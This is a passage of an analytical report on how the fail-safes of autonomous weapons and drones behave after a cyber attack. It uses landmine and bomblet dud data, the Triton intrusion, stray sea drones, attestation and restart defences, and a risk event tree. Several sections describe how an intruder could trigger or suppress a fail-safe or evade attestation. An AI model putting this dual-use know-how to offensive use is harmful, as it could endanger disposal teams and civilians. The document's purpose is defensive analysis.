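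Tests had largely missed this weakness in the self-destruct mechanism. Nearly every impact fuze works on the hard surface of a test range, so the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed there. In Lebanon, both mechanisms failed in 10% of bomblets. If the impact fuze failed in 25% of bomblets, an assumed figure, the self-destruct mechanism failed in 40% of those.

Some manufacturers argued that many of these duds were harmless because they had never armed. Norwegian researchers tested unarmed duds in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. About 24% exploded overall, as did 19.4% of the M85s, and the tests destroyed 32 mixers, according to *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, a presentation by the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid. A closed safe-and-arm device therefore protects people well during storage and launch, but it is much less likely to protect a child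 who picks up a damaged munition.

| Munition | Claimed failure rate | Test results | Evidence from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| American self-destructing mines | 0.01% | No live mines among 66,258 in one series; over 7% and over 10% duds for RAAM; 12% failures for Volcano | About 1.7% of the reported total found in one Kuwaiti sector, condition disputed |
| M85 bomblet | Below 1% | Above 1% in published Norwegian and later British tests | About 10% at three Lebanese sites; 4 to 8% in Iraq, from one expert's recollection |

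A large drone's fail-safe may be more reliable than an M85 bomblet's, because the drone has room for sturdier parts and does not have to survive being fired from a gun beside 48 others. In a notice added to its *M85* (2007) for the September 2025 re-release, Norwegian People's Aid says that the small size of bomblets forces designers to trade reliability against effectiveness. It also stresses that the number of munitions matters. If 10% fail, 500 missiles with single warheads leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each leave 47,500. Most autonomous weapons today are closer to the single warhead, but a cheap swarm would be closer to the bomblets.

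No comparable count exists for the fail-safes of autonomous weapons. The mine and bomblet data suggest that a buyer should distrust a claim of 99% reliability or better that rests only on a manufacturer's tests. Fail-safes would probably fail more often after a cyber attack than these data suggest, because nobody was trying to make the mine and bomblet mechanisms fail.

### How an attacker can use a fail-safe

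Attackers sometimes want to trigger a fail-safe. Jamming, for example, can start a weapon's lost-link behaviour and make it land or crash without any intrusion into its software. *Risks and Control Measures*, a review by Maathuis and Cools of research on autonomous weapon safety, describes a defence called ContainerDrone, which switches to a secure mode when it detects that an attack is overloading the drone's computer. This may save the drone, but it may also achieve the attacker's goal if that goal is only to end the mission. The review also cites research showing that false commands and false position signals can crash drones or let an intruder take them over.

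The consequences are worst when the fail-safe is an explosion. If software can set off a self-destruct charge, an intruder might explode the weapon beside the crew loading it or in the air over a town. A closed safe-and-arm device should prevent this if the self-destruct signal goes through the fuze. If designers add a separate charge so that they can always destroy the weapon, that charge needs its own safe-and-arm device.

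An attacker may instead want to suppress a fail-safe. Most American self-destructing mines have settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a networked weapon had the same settings, an intruder who changed it from 4 hours to 15 days would make it dangerous for 90 times as long, even though the timer still worked correctly. A maximum fixed in the hardware would prevent this.

If a fuze shares its battery with the main computer, an intruder can keep the fuze powered for longer by putting the computer into a low-power mode. A small separate battery that drains at a fixed rate avoids this problem, but it also prevents the owner from extending the weapon's life, which some commanders will dislike.

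The 2017 Triton attack shows that intruders do target safety equipment. According to public accounts, they reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they shut it down if, say, the pressure gets too high. The intruders put their own code on the controllers. Some controllers then detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led engineers to discover the intrusion. Investigators thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by mistake and were probably working towards physical damage.

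Nobody was hurt, so in one sense the fail-safe worked. But intruders could alter the plant's safety controllers, and if they had made fewer mistakes, the controllers might have done nothing in an emergency. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but it was set to allow them. A separate safety computer gives limited protection if an intruder can reach it through the same network and reprogram it.

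Fail-safes can also do harm without an attacker. According to the Army manual, about 0.5% of scatterable mines fail their electronic self-test and explode as soon as they arm. The others self-destruct during the last fifth of their set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. This helps an army that wants to cross the ground after four hours, but the explosions endanger anyone nearby.

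Complicated fail-safe rules create further problems. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, proposed a software "safety switch" for autonomous weapons. One rule would disarm a weapon that can no longer move or that non-combatants have captured. Other rules would destroy a weapon that can no longer move or that enemy forces have captured. The software would therefore have to tell non-combatants from soldiers. If it mistook a farmer who had captured the weapon for a soldier, it could destroy the weapon and kill the farmer.

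A more basic difficulty is that several rules can apply at once. A weapon that stops moving, for example, could meet the conditions for both disarming and self-destruction. Under Musandu's proposal, the command module would then cancel every action it has not yet carried out and wait for new information. Read literally, this could leave an immobile weapon armed because two fail-safes had responded. Musandu also accepts that tampering with the switch could release weapons. The proposal is only a sketch, but it shows why a fail-safe should have few conditions and a clear order of priority.

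### Air, sea and land

No single default action is always safe. Stopping a ground robot usually reduces the immediate danger, since it no longer runs anyone over or drives towards a target. But the robot and any explosive it carries stay where people can reach them, possibly for years. Self-destruction prevents this but may kill anyone next to the robot. Self-neutralisation is safer for people nearby when it triggers, but it leaves the explosive for a clearance team to remove.

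A drone that shuts down in flight falls on whatever is below, so flying on for a few minutes may be better if its navigation is still reliable. Detonating the warhead at height destroys it but scatters fragments over a wider area. A large reusable drone may carry several munitions that have to be dealt with separately.

A boat that stops stays afloat, but it can still be a hazard because other boats can run into it. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat ran into it, flipped over its deck and fell back into the sea, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Independent. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes video of the first boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed.

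A stopped boat also drifts. A current of half a metre a second carries it about 43 kilometres in a day, perhaps into a shipping lane or another country's waters. Scuttling the boat removes the obstacle but puts the explosive on the seabed, where it is hard to inspect.

Another accident a few weeks earlier shows that a stopped vessel may not stay stopped. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy vessel at Channel Islands Harbor in California on 23 June 2025. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the vessel received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", sped past the support boat and capsized it. The captain went into the water and was rescued.

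The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. A source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. There is no sign that either accident was a cyber attack. A physical switch that cut the engine's power during towing would have prevented the capsizing, regardless of the command. Recovery crews need the same protection from a compromised weapon because an attacker may deliberately send it a command.

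The right default therefore depends on where the weapon is, what is below or beside it, and whether it can still navigate. A program can account for these factors, but the enemy may have altered it. A sensible design has the main computer control how the vehicle stops and a simpler mechanism control the explosive.

### Independence from the compromised computer

One way to test whether a fail-safe is independent is to assume that an intruder has complete control of the main computer. If the intruder can still arm the warhead, delay the timer or reconnect the fuze, the fail-safe is not independent, no matter how much code checks that it is working. To pass, the fail-safe needs its own power, its own clock and a direct physical way to interrupt the detonator. The main computer should not be able to rewrite the fail-safe's program, and ideally the fail-safe has no program at all.

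The main computer may still need some influence over when the warhead is disabled. For example, an owner might want a drone returning to base to disable its warhead early. Designers can allow the computer to make the warhead safe sooner but never later. An intruder could then waste the weapon by disabling the warhead, which is a military loss but endangers few people. Self-destruction needs stricter limits because an early explosion can kill.

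This independence has drawbacks. If a hardware timer disables the warhead after six hours, the owner cannot use it against a target that appears in the seventh. The extra parts also add weight and can themselves fail. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle, at least for simple munitions. According to a 2002 estimate in the American paper, self-destruction and self-deactivation would add less than $20 to the cost of a new mine.

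A fail-safe can make a weapon more useful to its owners if they trust it. In the Gulf War, several American commanders were reluctant to scatter mines where their own troops might have to go, partly because they feared that the mines would not switch themselves off. If an intruder could have altered the fail-safe, the owners have to treat every weapon as live.

A fail-safe that does not depend on the computer can still fail. The M85 had no computer to hack, yet it failed about one time in ten at the sites in Lebanon. Its two ways of exploding shared a slide, so a single dent could disable both (a common-cause failure). UNIDIR points out that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly and directly can fail despite careful design and several layers of back-up, as happened with Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Adding another layer helps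 less if it depends on the same part as the others or makes the machine harder to understand. Norwegian People's Aid also warns that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make bomblets less predictable for the people who clear them.

Physically independent fail-safes still matter most after a cyber attack, because one software change can switch off the same protection in a whole fleet, while mechanical and electrical faults usually affect only some weapons. For the loitering munition, a reasonable design would have a mechanical safe-and-arm device and a hardware timer that starts at launch. Soon after the six hours of fuel run out, the timer would permanently break the circuit to an electrical detonator. As a backup, the fuze would run on its own small battery, which would go flat within days. If the munition crashed in a field, its warhead would still contain explosive, but once the circuit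 was broken or the battery was flat, an intruder in the main computer could not set it off.

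## Recovering, repairing or clearing a compromised weapon

Even a fail-safe that works can leave an intact warhead in a field or adrift at sea. The owner may want the weapon back, to use it again or to keep its secrets. The attacker wants it to stay out of action. People who live or work nearby want the explosive made safe, whoever owns it. These aims conflict. If the owner repairs the weapon, the attacker has to face it again. An attack that permanently locks the owner out also prevents them from disarming the warhead or telling a neighbouring country where it is.

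### The owner's steps

A full recovery has seven steps:

1. Detect the compromise, for example from a route that does not match the orders. Vignard questions how operators could do this for a weapon in a place with no communications.
2. Replace the cryptographic keys, so that an intruder who stole the old ones can no longer send valid orders.
3. Regain contact by a route that the intruder does not control.
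4. Recall the weapon or send it somewhere empty, and disable the warhead if the fuze allows it.
5. Restore a trusted copy of the software.
6. Verify that the weapon is really running that copy.
7. Return it to service.

The second and third steps depend on each other. The owner needs contact with the weapon to send new keys, but can't trust that contact without keys the intruder lacks. One solution is to store a spare set of keys in protected hardware before launch and use it only for recovery. If the intruder has read the spare set too, the owner has to reach the weapon physically.

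Time is also short for any weapon that flies. The loitering munition from the earlier example has two hours of fuel left when the attack reaches it, so its owner has to finish the first four steps in that time. The remaining steps can wait until after it lands, if it lands safely. For a cheap one-way munition, the owner may sensibly skip the repair and try only to bring it down somewhere empty.

### Proving what software is running

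The sixth step is difficult because a compromised computer can give false answers about itself. Remote attestation is a way for a computer to prove to someone else what software it contains. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange:

1. The owner's computer sends the device a challenge, which is a number it has not used before.
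2. A protected routine on the device combines the challenge, the contents of its program memory and a secret key into a short code.
3. The device sends back the code.
4. The owner's computer checks whether the code matches a clean copy of the software.

In symbols, the device calculates

*H* = MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(challenge ‖ memory)

where ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined together. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose result changes unpredictably if anything in the brackets changes. Because the challenge is new each time, an intruder cannot record a good answer and send it again later. The method also relies on no ordinary program on the device being able to read the key *K*, which requires some support from the hardware.

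Researchers have tried to do without that hardware. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper on secure software updates, concludes that software-only attestation works only over a direct connection and with an idealised checksum. This method would therefore be poorly suited to a weapon that communicates through satellites or relays. *Privaros* (2020) describes a better protected delivery drone, in which a separate, secure part of the processor holds the key and records each piece of software as the drone starts up. An aviation authority can then check that nobody has tampered with the core software. This can reveal an altered operating system at start-up, but detecting changes made in flight requires other methods.

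### When a passed check is misleading

An owner can still wrongly trust a repaired weapon. In the simple devices that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon studied, the check covers the program memory. If a weapon keeps its target list in data memory, an intruder could edit the list and the weapon would still pass. A weapon with a supplier's backdoor would also pass, because the owner's "clean" copy contains the same backdoor.

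The check also applies only to the moment when it runs. Malicious code can run between checks, then erase itself and leave the correct program in place before the next one. It does not need the schedule in advance, because it may be able to monitor the channel that carries the request for each check. Computer scientists call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, the "TOCTOU" in the paper's title.

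De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, with two colleagues, designed a small piece of hardware called RATA to detect code that erases itself. RATA records when the program memory last changed, in a place that software cannot alter, and the device includes this record in its answer when the owner checks it. Code that erases itself changes the program memory, which updates the record. The owner can then compare the time of the last change with that of the last authorised update. The team proved mathematically that the design meets its specification, and built it for a very simple processor with about 64 kilobytes of memory. A large AI model in a drone would need a different design based on the same principle.

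*Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) covers stronger checks, which catch subtler attacks but need more hardware and running time. Some of them record the sequence of instructions a program carried out. The paper also warns that a compromised controller can falsely report carrying out a physical command. A weapon could, for example, falsely report that its warhead is disarmed, so a disposal team should trust a sensor wired directly to the fuze more than a message from the main computer.

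An experiment on a road-traffic system gives an idea of how long these checks take. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) simulated an emergency vehicle that sends a real roadside computer a request to change a traffic light. Before changing the light, the computer looks up the latest proof that its own software is intact. In 50 runs, the whole decision took 423 milliseconds on average, of which the lookup took only 33, and 95% of decisions took less than about 560 milliseconds.

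The age of the proof turned out to matter more than the delay. The system renewed its proof every 2 seconds and tolerated gaps of up to 10. Under the researchers' rule, the proof must not be older at the moment of decision than the time the vehicle had left when it asked. If *v* is the vehicle's speed, *A* the age of the proof when it asks and *L* the time the decision takes, it has to ask at a distance of at least

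*d* = *v* × (*A* + *L*)

At the loitering munition's top speed of 190 kilometres an hour, this gives about 135 metres for a proof 2 seconds old and about 560 metres for one 10 seconds old. These figures are optimistic for a weapon because a satellite link would be slower than the short-range network in the experiment. If the owner checked only once an hour, the munition could fly 190 kilometres between checks.

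The experiment also ran the program that checked the proof on the same machine as the software being checked, a weakness that a weapon designer could easily copy. As Nikou and colleagues acknowledge, a compromised machine can ignore a failed check. They suggest putting the verifier on a separate computer, or having the traffic signal obtain the result independently. A weapon's equivalent would be an arming circuit that stays open unless it receives a recent passing result from outside the main computer. An intruder could still keep the warhead from arming by blocking the result, but could not arm it by suppressing a failed one.

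### Restarts and a simple backup controller

A weapon can also recover by itself by restarting its computer from a copy of the software that nobody can overwrite. This removes whatever an intruder has added since the last start. A flying machine cannot stop during the restart, so it needs something to keep it stable.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, combined regular restarts with a backup controller, a simple program that does nothing except keep the machine within safe limits. The complex main controller, which carries out the mission, runs the rest of the time. The cycle works like this:

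1. A separate timer chip forces a restart, which the main computer cannot prevent.
2. The computer loads clean software from read-only memory with all its outside connections switched off.
3. The backup controller steadies the machine.
4. Another program calculates how long an intruder with full control would need to put the machine beyond recovery, allowing for the time of the next restart.
5. The computer sets the timer to a shorter period than that. The timer accepts one setting per cycle, so an intruder cannot extend it later.
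6. The connections and the main controller come back on.

The method relies on inertia, since even an intruder with full control needs some time to crash a helicopter or overheat a building.

The team tested it on a laboratory helicopter with two fans. The computer restarted in 390 milliseconds, and the longest safe period before the next restart was 1.23 seconds. In three kinds of simulated attack, including one that turned off the fans as soon as the connections came back, the helicopter never hit the surface below it. With this protection, though, the main controller was available only 64.3% of the time on average, and under the worst attack the helicopter made no progress towards its goal. A simulated warehouse heating system, which changes slowly, could go up to 6,235 seconds between restarts and was available 99.9% of the time.

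A weapon that restarted every second or so could hardly use a satellite link, because connecting and proving its identity may take longer than that. But the right interval depends on what the designer wants to prevent. If the nearest village is 10 kilometres from the loitering munition, an intruder needs at least 190 seconds to fly it there. A restart every two minutes could interrupt the flight, provided that the backup controller then turns the munition round. This would not protect people directly below, and it assumes that the munition can determine its position. Abdi and colleagues say their guarantee does not hold if someone jams the sensors, including the GPS receiver.

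Restarting also leaves the original flaw in place, so the intruder may come straight back in. Whether restarts help depends on when the intruder is most likely to succeed. Suppose that an attack has a 5% chance of working in the first 20 minutes after a start and none afterwards. Without restarts, the chance of a successful attack over a six-hour flight is 5%. With a restart every 20 minutes the intruder gets 18 attempts, and the chance rises to

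1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup> ≈ 60%

If the intruder instead needs at least half an hour of uninterrupted work, the same restarts reduce the chance to zero. The team also randomly changed how the software arranges its memory and tasks after each restart, which can make an old attack harder to repeat.

The backup controller has to be trustworthy, which is easier to ensure for a small program, particularly one with a mathematical proof like those in the HACMS programme. However, "safe" in this kind of engineering means that the machine does not crash. A backup controller can meet that standard by keeping an armed munition flying steadily, without protecting people from it. For a weapon, the safe limits should also require the warhead to be disabled.

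### Why a repair brings the danger back

Repairing a weapon's software also restores its ability to find and attack targets. If the software is reloaded from a copy in read-only storage, that copy may include the mission as it stood at launch. A restart could then bring back old orders, even if the owner has since removed a captured radar from the target list or called off the attack. A safer design would load only the program from read-only memory and keep the weapon from attacking until it receives new authorisation. This would make automatic recovery much less useful for a weapon designed to work without a command link, which is probably why some commanders would object.

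How much an attack achieves over a longer period depends on how quickly the owner can repair the damage. Suppose that a networked gun on the ground is out of action for 6 hours on average after each compromise, and that the attacker then needs 18 hours on average to compromise it again. The share of time it spends out of action is

6 ÷ (6 + 18) = 25%

The gun works for the other 75% of the time. This is its availability, which Abdi's team measured, and it is also the share of time that the gun endangers the people it might attack. If the owner cuts the average outage to 3 hours, the share of time the gun is out of action falls to about 14%. If the owner instead closes the flaw and the attacker needs ten days to find another, it falls to 2.4%. A repair that only restarts the old software leaves the attacker's 18 hours unchanged or shortens them, since the attacker already knows the way in.

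The average also doesn't show when the outages happen. Four such guns with unrelated outages would all be down together only 0.4% of the time. An attacker who has found a flaw that all four share may be able to disable them at the same moment, for example while a convoy passes. That is far more useful militarily than scattered outages with the same average, but the attacker has to be sure that the outage will last until the convoy is through.

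People near the gun do not know when it will restart. If outages end at random times, the gun has about a 15% chance of coming back into service during an hour that a disposal team spends beside it. The owner could prevent this by stopping repair attempts once a team is on the way, but an owner at war may not want to reveal that the gun is down. The team therefore needs a physical way to cut the gun's power.

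### Dead or silent

The attacker has to judge from a distance whether the attack worked, and often the only evidence is that the weapon has stopped transmitting. But a working weapon may also be silent because its antenna is broken, it is waiting, or its owner wants the attacker to think it is disabled.

If *p* is the attacker's estimate, before listening, of the chance that the weapon is dead, and *s* is the chance that a working one would be silent, then the chance that a silent weapon is dead is

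*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

If an attacker is initially 60% sure that a weapon is dead, and working weapons of its type are silent half the time, silence raises that estimate to 75%. If working weapons are always silent, as the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July seems to have been, the estimate stays at 60% however long the attacker listens. Silence can make the attacker 95% sure only if working weapons of that type are silent less than about 8% of the time. The most autonomous weapons are therefore the hardest to confirm as dead, because they have the least need to transmit.

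Photographs do not always show whether a weapon is armed. In August 2026 an unknown sea drone drifted close to the Neptun Alpha gas platform off Romania. Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep* reports the findings of the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who thought the drone was probably Russian. He said it looked inert, with seagulls gathered on its hull. He saw no impact fuzes on the bow, so it may not have carried a warhead designed to explode on contact, but it had a large hangar with a hatch, which could have held rockets or small flying drones. Even with clear photographs he could not establish whether it was armed, and an attacker hundreds of kilometres away would usually know less. A Romanian F-16 fired its cannon at the boat, and disposal specialists then destroyed what was left.

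An attacker who keeps access to the weapon's computer can monitor the weapon from the inside. This gives better evidence of its condition than observing it from outside, but the owner may discover the intrusion and leave the connection open to send false reports. Relying on this access also gives the attacker a reason to leave part of the computer running, while a disposal team would want all of it shut down.

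### Sea drones adrift

Most of the recent public cases of armed machines found far from their owners involve sea drones. Unlike the aircraft that came down in Finland and the Baltic states, a boat can stay afloat for a long time after it loses its link, and currents can carry it into a harbour. Turkish authorities have recorded a series of sea and air drones along the country's coast since late 2025, in districts including Samsun, Zonguldak and Istanbul, according to Fakti.bg's *Sea drone without explosives washes up near Turkish Black Sea town*. The table lists six finds from 2026, including one flying drone that washed ashore and one set of fragments.

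| Date | Place | Condition | Explosive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Lefkada, Greece | Engine running, circling in a cave | Accounts conflict | Fishermen towed it in; experts dismantled it |
| 5 June | Constanța, Romania | Tangled in a floating barrier in the port | Yes | It exploded |
| July | Karaburun, Turkey | Wreckage of a flying drone on the shore | Yes | Controlled detonation |
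| August | Karasu, Turkey | Ashore | None | Police sent it for destruction |
| August | Near Neptun Alpha, Romania | Drifting | Unknown | Cannon fire, then a disposal team |
| 22 August | Tuzla, Romania | Fragments near a beach | Yes | Controlled detonation |

At least three of the six still had explosives. The sample is too small to give a rate, and it is skewed because armed drones make the news more easily than empty ones. Officials blamed electronic attack only for the boat at Constanța, and none of the accounts describes an intrusion into software. The cases are still relevant to cyber attacks because a boat that loses contact for any reason poses the same problem to whoever finds it.

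The Constanța boat shows both how an owner can help and where a fail-safe can go wrong. *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming* (Butun, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian Navy said Russian electronic warfare had caused it to lose control of the boat, while Russia's embassy called any attempt to link it to Moscow "completely groundless". *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the boat passed through a gap only 18 metres wide and ended up about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance. It lay beside the rescue service's pier, opposite grain and liquid cargo terminals.

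Ukraine had warned Romania that it had lost control of the boat. The authorities evacuated the area before the boat blew up, and nobody was hurt. The Maritime Executive treats the explosion as self-destruction. If so, the mechanism worked, but it went off inside a port, where it could have done far more damage than in the open sea. Butun, citing Romanian media, says instead that the boat exploded during an inspection, in which case people may have been much closer to it. Either way, a warning is most useful if it includes when the weapon is due to destroy itself, but an owner may prefer to keep that secret.

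The fishermen who first handled the boat at Lefkada had no such warning. They found it moving in circles in a cave and towed it to a public marina with its engine still running, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). Officials said it had three detonators, according to Marine Link's *Fishermen Find Ukrainian-Made Naval Drone in Greek Island Cave* (2026), a Reuters report.

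Accounts differ on whether the boat carried explosives. The Maritime Executive reported that military experts found none, while a retired coast guard admiral believed the boat was armed and ready to explode. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa later reported, citing the Greek authorities, that it had carried nearly 100 kilograms of explosive, which experts destroyed at a range near Astakos. If the later account is right, the first assessment could have led people to treat a live weapon as safe.

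Sources disagreed even about the model. *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (Schrijver, 2026) recounts that Greek officials called the weapon a Magura V3, the news site Militarnyi thought it looked more like a V5, and Sutton identified it as a different Ukrainian type, the Kozak Mamay. Sutton also warned that AI had altered many of the photographs in circulation. Altered images are a new hazard for disposal teams, who often use pictures to identify the fuze before they approach.

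Nobody has explained convincingly how the boat reached Greece. One theory is that it went out of control in the Black Sea and currents carried it through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. This is unlikely because the engine was still running, and the boat would normally have run out of fuel long before. A launch from a nearby ship, perhaps to attack a tanker carrying Russian oil, would better explain the running engine. Ukraine apologised to Greece in June, according to Teraz.sk's *Ukrajina sa ospravedlnila za nález námorného dronu pri ostrove Lefkada* (2026). Greece had reportedly told Ukraine to remove any other combat drones it might have left in the Mediterranean, according to the Ukrainian site Bagnet. Removing them would be difficult if Ukraine had lost contact with them.

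### Disposal, capture and anti-tamper devices

Disposal specialists can deal with a weapon where it lies or take it apart. Blowing it up destroys the explosive without requiring anyone to understand the software, and teams did this with the finds at Karaburun and Tuzla. Daily Sabah's *Suspected explosive-laden drone found, destroyed on Istanbul coast* reports that members of the public discovered the wreckage at Karaburun and specialists then found the charge still attached. At Tuzla, Romanian navy divers confirmed that the fragments contained an explosive device, according to a defence ministry statement carried by the Russian state outlet Vesti. A controlled detonation needs an empty area and destroys evidence of what went wrong.

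Taking the weapon apart preserves the evidence but keeps people beside it for longer. At Lefkada the experts removed the batteries, which normally prevents an electrical fuze from firing and the computer from restarting. The Greek military then moved the boat to Attica for technical analysis, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Investigations Into Lefkada Sea Drone Continue* (2026). Investigators wanted its position records and control systems to find out where it came from. The owner of a compromised weapon needs to examine it in the same way to learn how the intruder got in and whether the rest of the fleet has the same flaw.

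Greece is friendly to Ukraine, but an enemy could study a captured boat in the same way. It could also repair the boat and use it, or reuse its explosive in something else, which requires no access to the software. If the boat holds keys that the whole fleet shares, the owner has to replace them in every other boat, including any it cannot contact. The owner can also ask the satellite company to block the boat's terminal, but this cuts off the owner's contact with the boat as well.

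To guard against capture, an owner can fit anti-tamper devices, which react when somebody opens or moves the weapon. Some erase the keys and the software, while others set off an explosive. Erasing the data protects most of the secrets without endangering whoever opens the case, though it also removes the records that investigators need. An explosive device protects the hardware as well, but it reacts the same way to an enemy engineer, a fisherman towing the weapon or a disposal expert. If the device reacts to a loss of power, removing the batteries could set it off.

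A cyber attack makes explosive anti-tamper devices harder to justify. The owner may normally be able to switch one off by radio before its own recovery crew arrives, but after an intrusion it cannot trust that the order has worked. If a weapon has such a device, the device should run on the same small battery as the fuze, so that it cannot outlast the warhead's ability to explode by itself. The owner should be willing to tell a neighbouring country's disposal team that the device is there. Ukraine's warning to Romania suggests that an owner at war will sometimes share such information with a friendly government, though an enemy's disposal team is much less likely to receive it.

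## Estimating the residual risk and choosing between disabling and destroying

After a cyber attack, a disposal team approaching a silent drone, an owner trying to recover it and a defender deciding whether to shoot at it all have to judge how dangerous it still is. An event tree can organise that judgement by following a weapon through a series of yes-or-no questions and multiplying the probabilities along each path. The probability at each question applies only to the weapons that reach it.

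1. Did the attack stop the weapon from selecting and attacking targets? *S* is the chance that it did.
2. If the weapon did not stop, does an intruder control it? *C* is the chance of this.
3. If it stopped, did its fail-safe make the warhead harmless? *F* is the chance that the fail-safe works when nobody has interfered with it.
4. If the warhead is still live, did the owner get the weapon working again? *R* is the chance of a restart.
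5. Was anyone exposed, meaning close enough for the weapon to hurt them while it was dangerous? *E* is the chance of this.

*H* is the chance that the weapon kills or injures somebody who is exposed. The expected number of cases of harm is the number of weapons on each path multiplied by *E* and *H*, added up over all the paths.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a cyber attack reaches 100 weapons and stops 90, so 10 keep attacking. If the fail-safe is 95% reliable and the attack doesn't affect it, on average 4.5 of the 90 stopped weapons still have live warheads.

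But the fail-safe may run on the computer that the intruder has just entered. If the attack also defeats the fail-safe in 20% of cases, the fail-safe has its normal 95% chance of working only in the other 80%. The number of stopped weapons with live warheads is then

90 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 21.6

The attack stopped as many weapons as before but left nearly five times as many of them live. To complete the tree, we assume that the intruder controls one of the ten weapons that never stopped, and that the owner restarts 10% of the stopped weapons that are still live.

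| Outcome | Weapons | *E* | *H* | Expected cases of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped, warhead safe | 68.4 | any | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped, warhead live | 19.4 | 5% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Restarted by the owner | 2.2 | 60% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Never stopped | 9 | 60% | 50% | 2.7 |
| Under hostile control | 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.8 |

The total is about 4.3 cases of harm, of which the ten weapons that never stopped cause 3.5. Making the fail-safe fully independent of the attack would reduce the total to 3.7. Stopping 95 weapons instead of 90 would reduce it to 2.6, even with the weaker fail-safe. Over a few days, then, the attacker's success rate affects the total more than the danger remaining in the stopped weapons.

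This changes over a longer period. The weapons that never stopped run out of fuel or ammunition, but a live warhead stays where it fell. If the chance that somebody comes across a given wreck is 5% a year and nobody clears the area, the chance over 20 years is 64%. The 19 live wrecks would then cause about 2.5 cases of harm instead of 0.2, so an estimate of residual risk is incomplete unless it states the period it covers.

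### When one attack defeats two protections

In general, if *β* is the chance that the attack defeats the fail-safe as well, the share of stopped weapons that still have a live warhead is

*β* + (1 − *β*) × (1 − *F*)

This is a common-cause failure, which Rausand and Lundteigen's engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe as a threat to the whole benefit of redundancy. According to the formula, if *β* is 20%, raising the fail-safe's reliability from 95% to 99.9% only reduces the number of live warheads from 21.6 to 18.1. Halving *β* to 10% and leaving the reliability at 95% reduces the number from 21.6 to about 13.

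Adding a second fail-safe, also 95% reliable, makes little difference if the same intrusion defeats both, since 18.2 warheads stay live. If the second is a separate mechanical or electrical device that the attack cannot affect, the number falls to 1.1. A buyer should therefore find out what the two fail-safes share before asking how reliable each is.

The nuclear industry has tried to measure how often one cause disables several components. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates from American power plants. For a pair of similar components, the estimate is the share of all failures that disabled both. This share is about 1.1% for motor-driven pumps, but 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as heat, vibration or electromagnetic interference, which can easily reach both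 pumps at once.

Both figures are far below the 20% in the example, but they come from accidents, and an intruder may deliberately look for a weakness that two components share. The value of *β* also depends so heavily on the design that a single figure for all weapons would not mean much. It could be close to 100% for a fail-safe that is just another program on the compromised computer, and close to zero for a mechanical timer.

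Even the nuclear data are getting sparser. The American database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, which is good for the plants but makes the estimates less certain. Digital control systems are the closest match to a weapon's computer, but a study of them was unfinished when Ma and colleagues wrote. They argue that when one digital system can disable several components, analysts should model that dependency explicitly instead of relying on a general factor. For a weapon, this means tracing which parts of the fuze, timer and battery the main computer can reach.

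### Measured quantities and guesses

| Quantity | Closest public evidence | Status for a weapon under cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, attack stops the weapon | Ukrainian counts of drones lost to jamming and spoofing | Guess |
| *C*, hostile control | American security tests | Guess |
| *F*, fail-safe works | Landmines and cluster bomblets | Measured for those munitions only |
| *β*, attack also defeats the fail-safe | Nuclear plant components | Guess |
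| *R*, owner restarts it | Laboratory restarts | Guess |
| *E* and *H*, exposure and injury | Stray drones, rough-handling tests of duds | Mostly guesses |
| Interception rate | Ukrainian air defence reports | Measured, by one side in a war |

The Ukrainian counts come closest to measuring *S*, although they concern electronic attack. On 2 October 2024 Russia launched 105 drones, of which Ukraine shot down 78 and listed 23 (22%) as "lost" to electronic warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), which relays an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) reports that the share had reached 45% two months later. Janes (2025), a defence publisher, quotes the Ukrainian air force's figures for 17 June 2025, when Ukraine shot down 262 of 440 drones and other weapons and another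 166 were lost.

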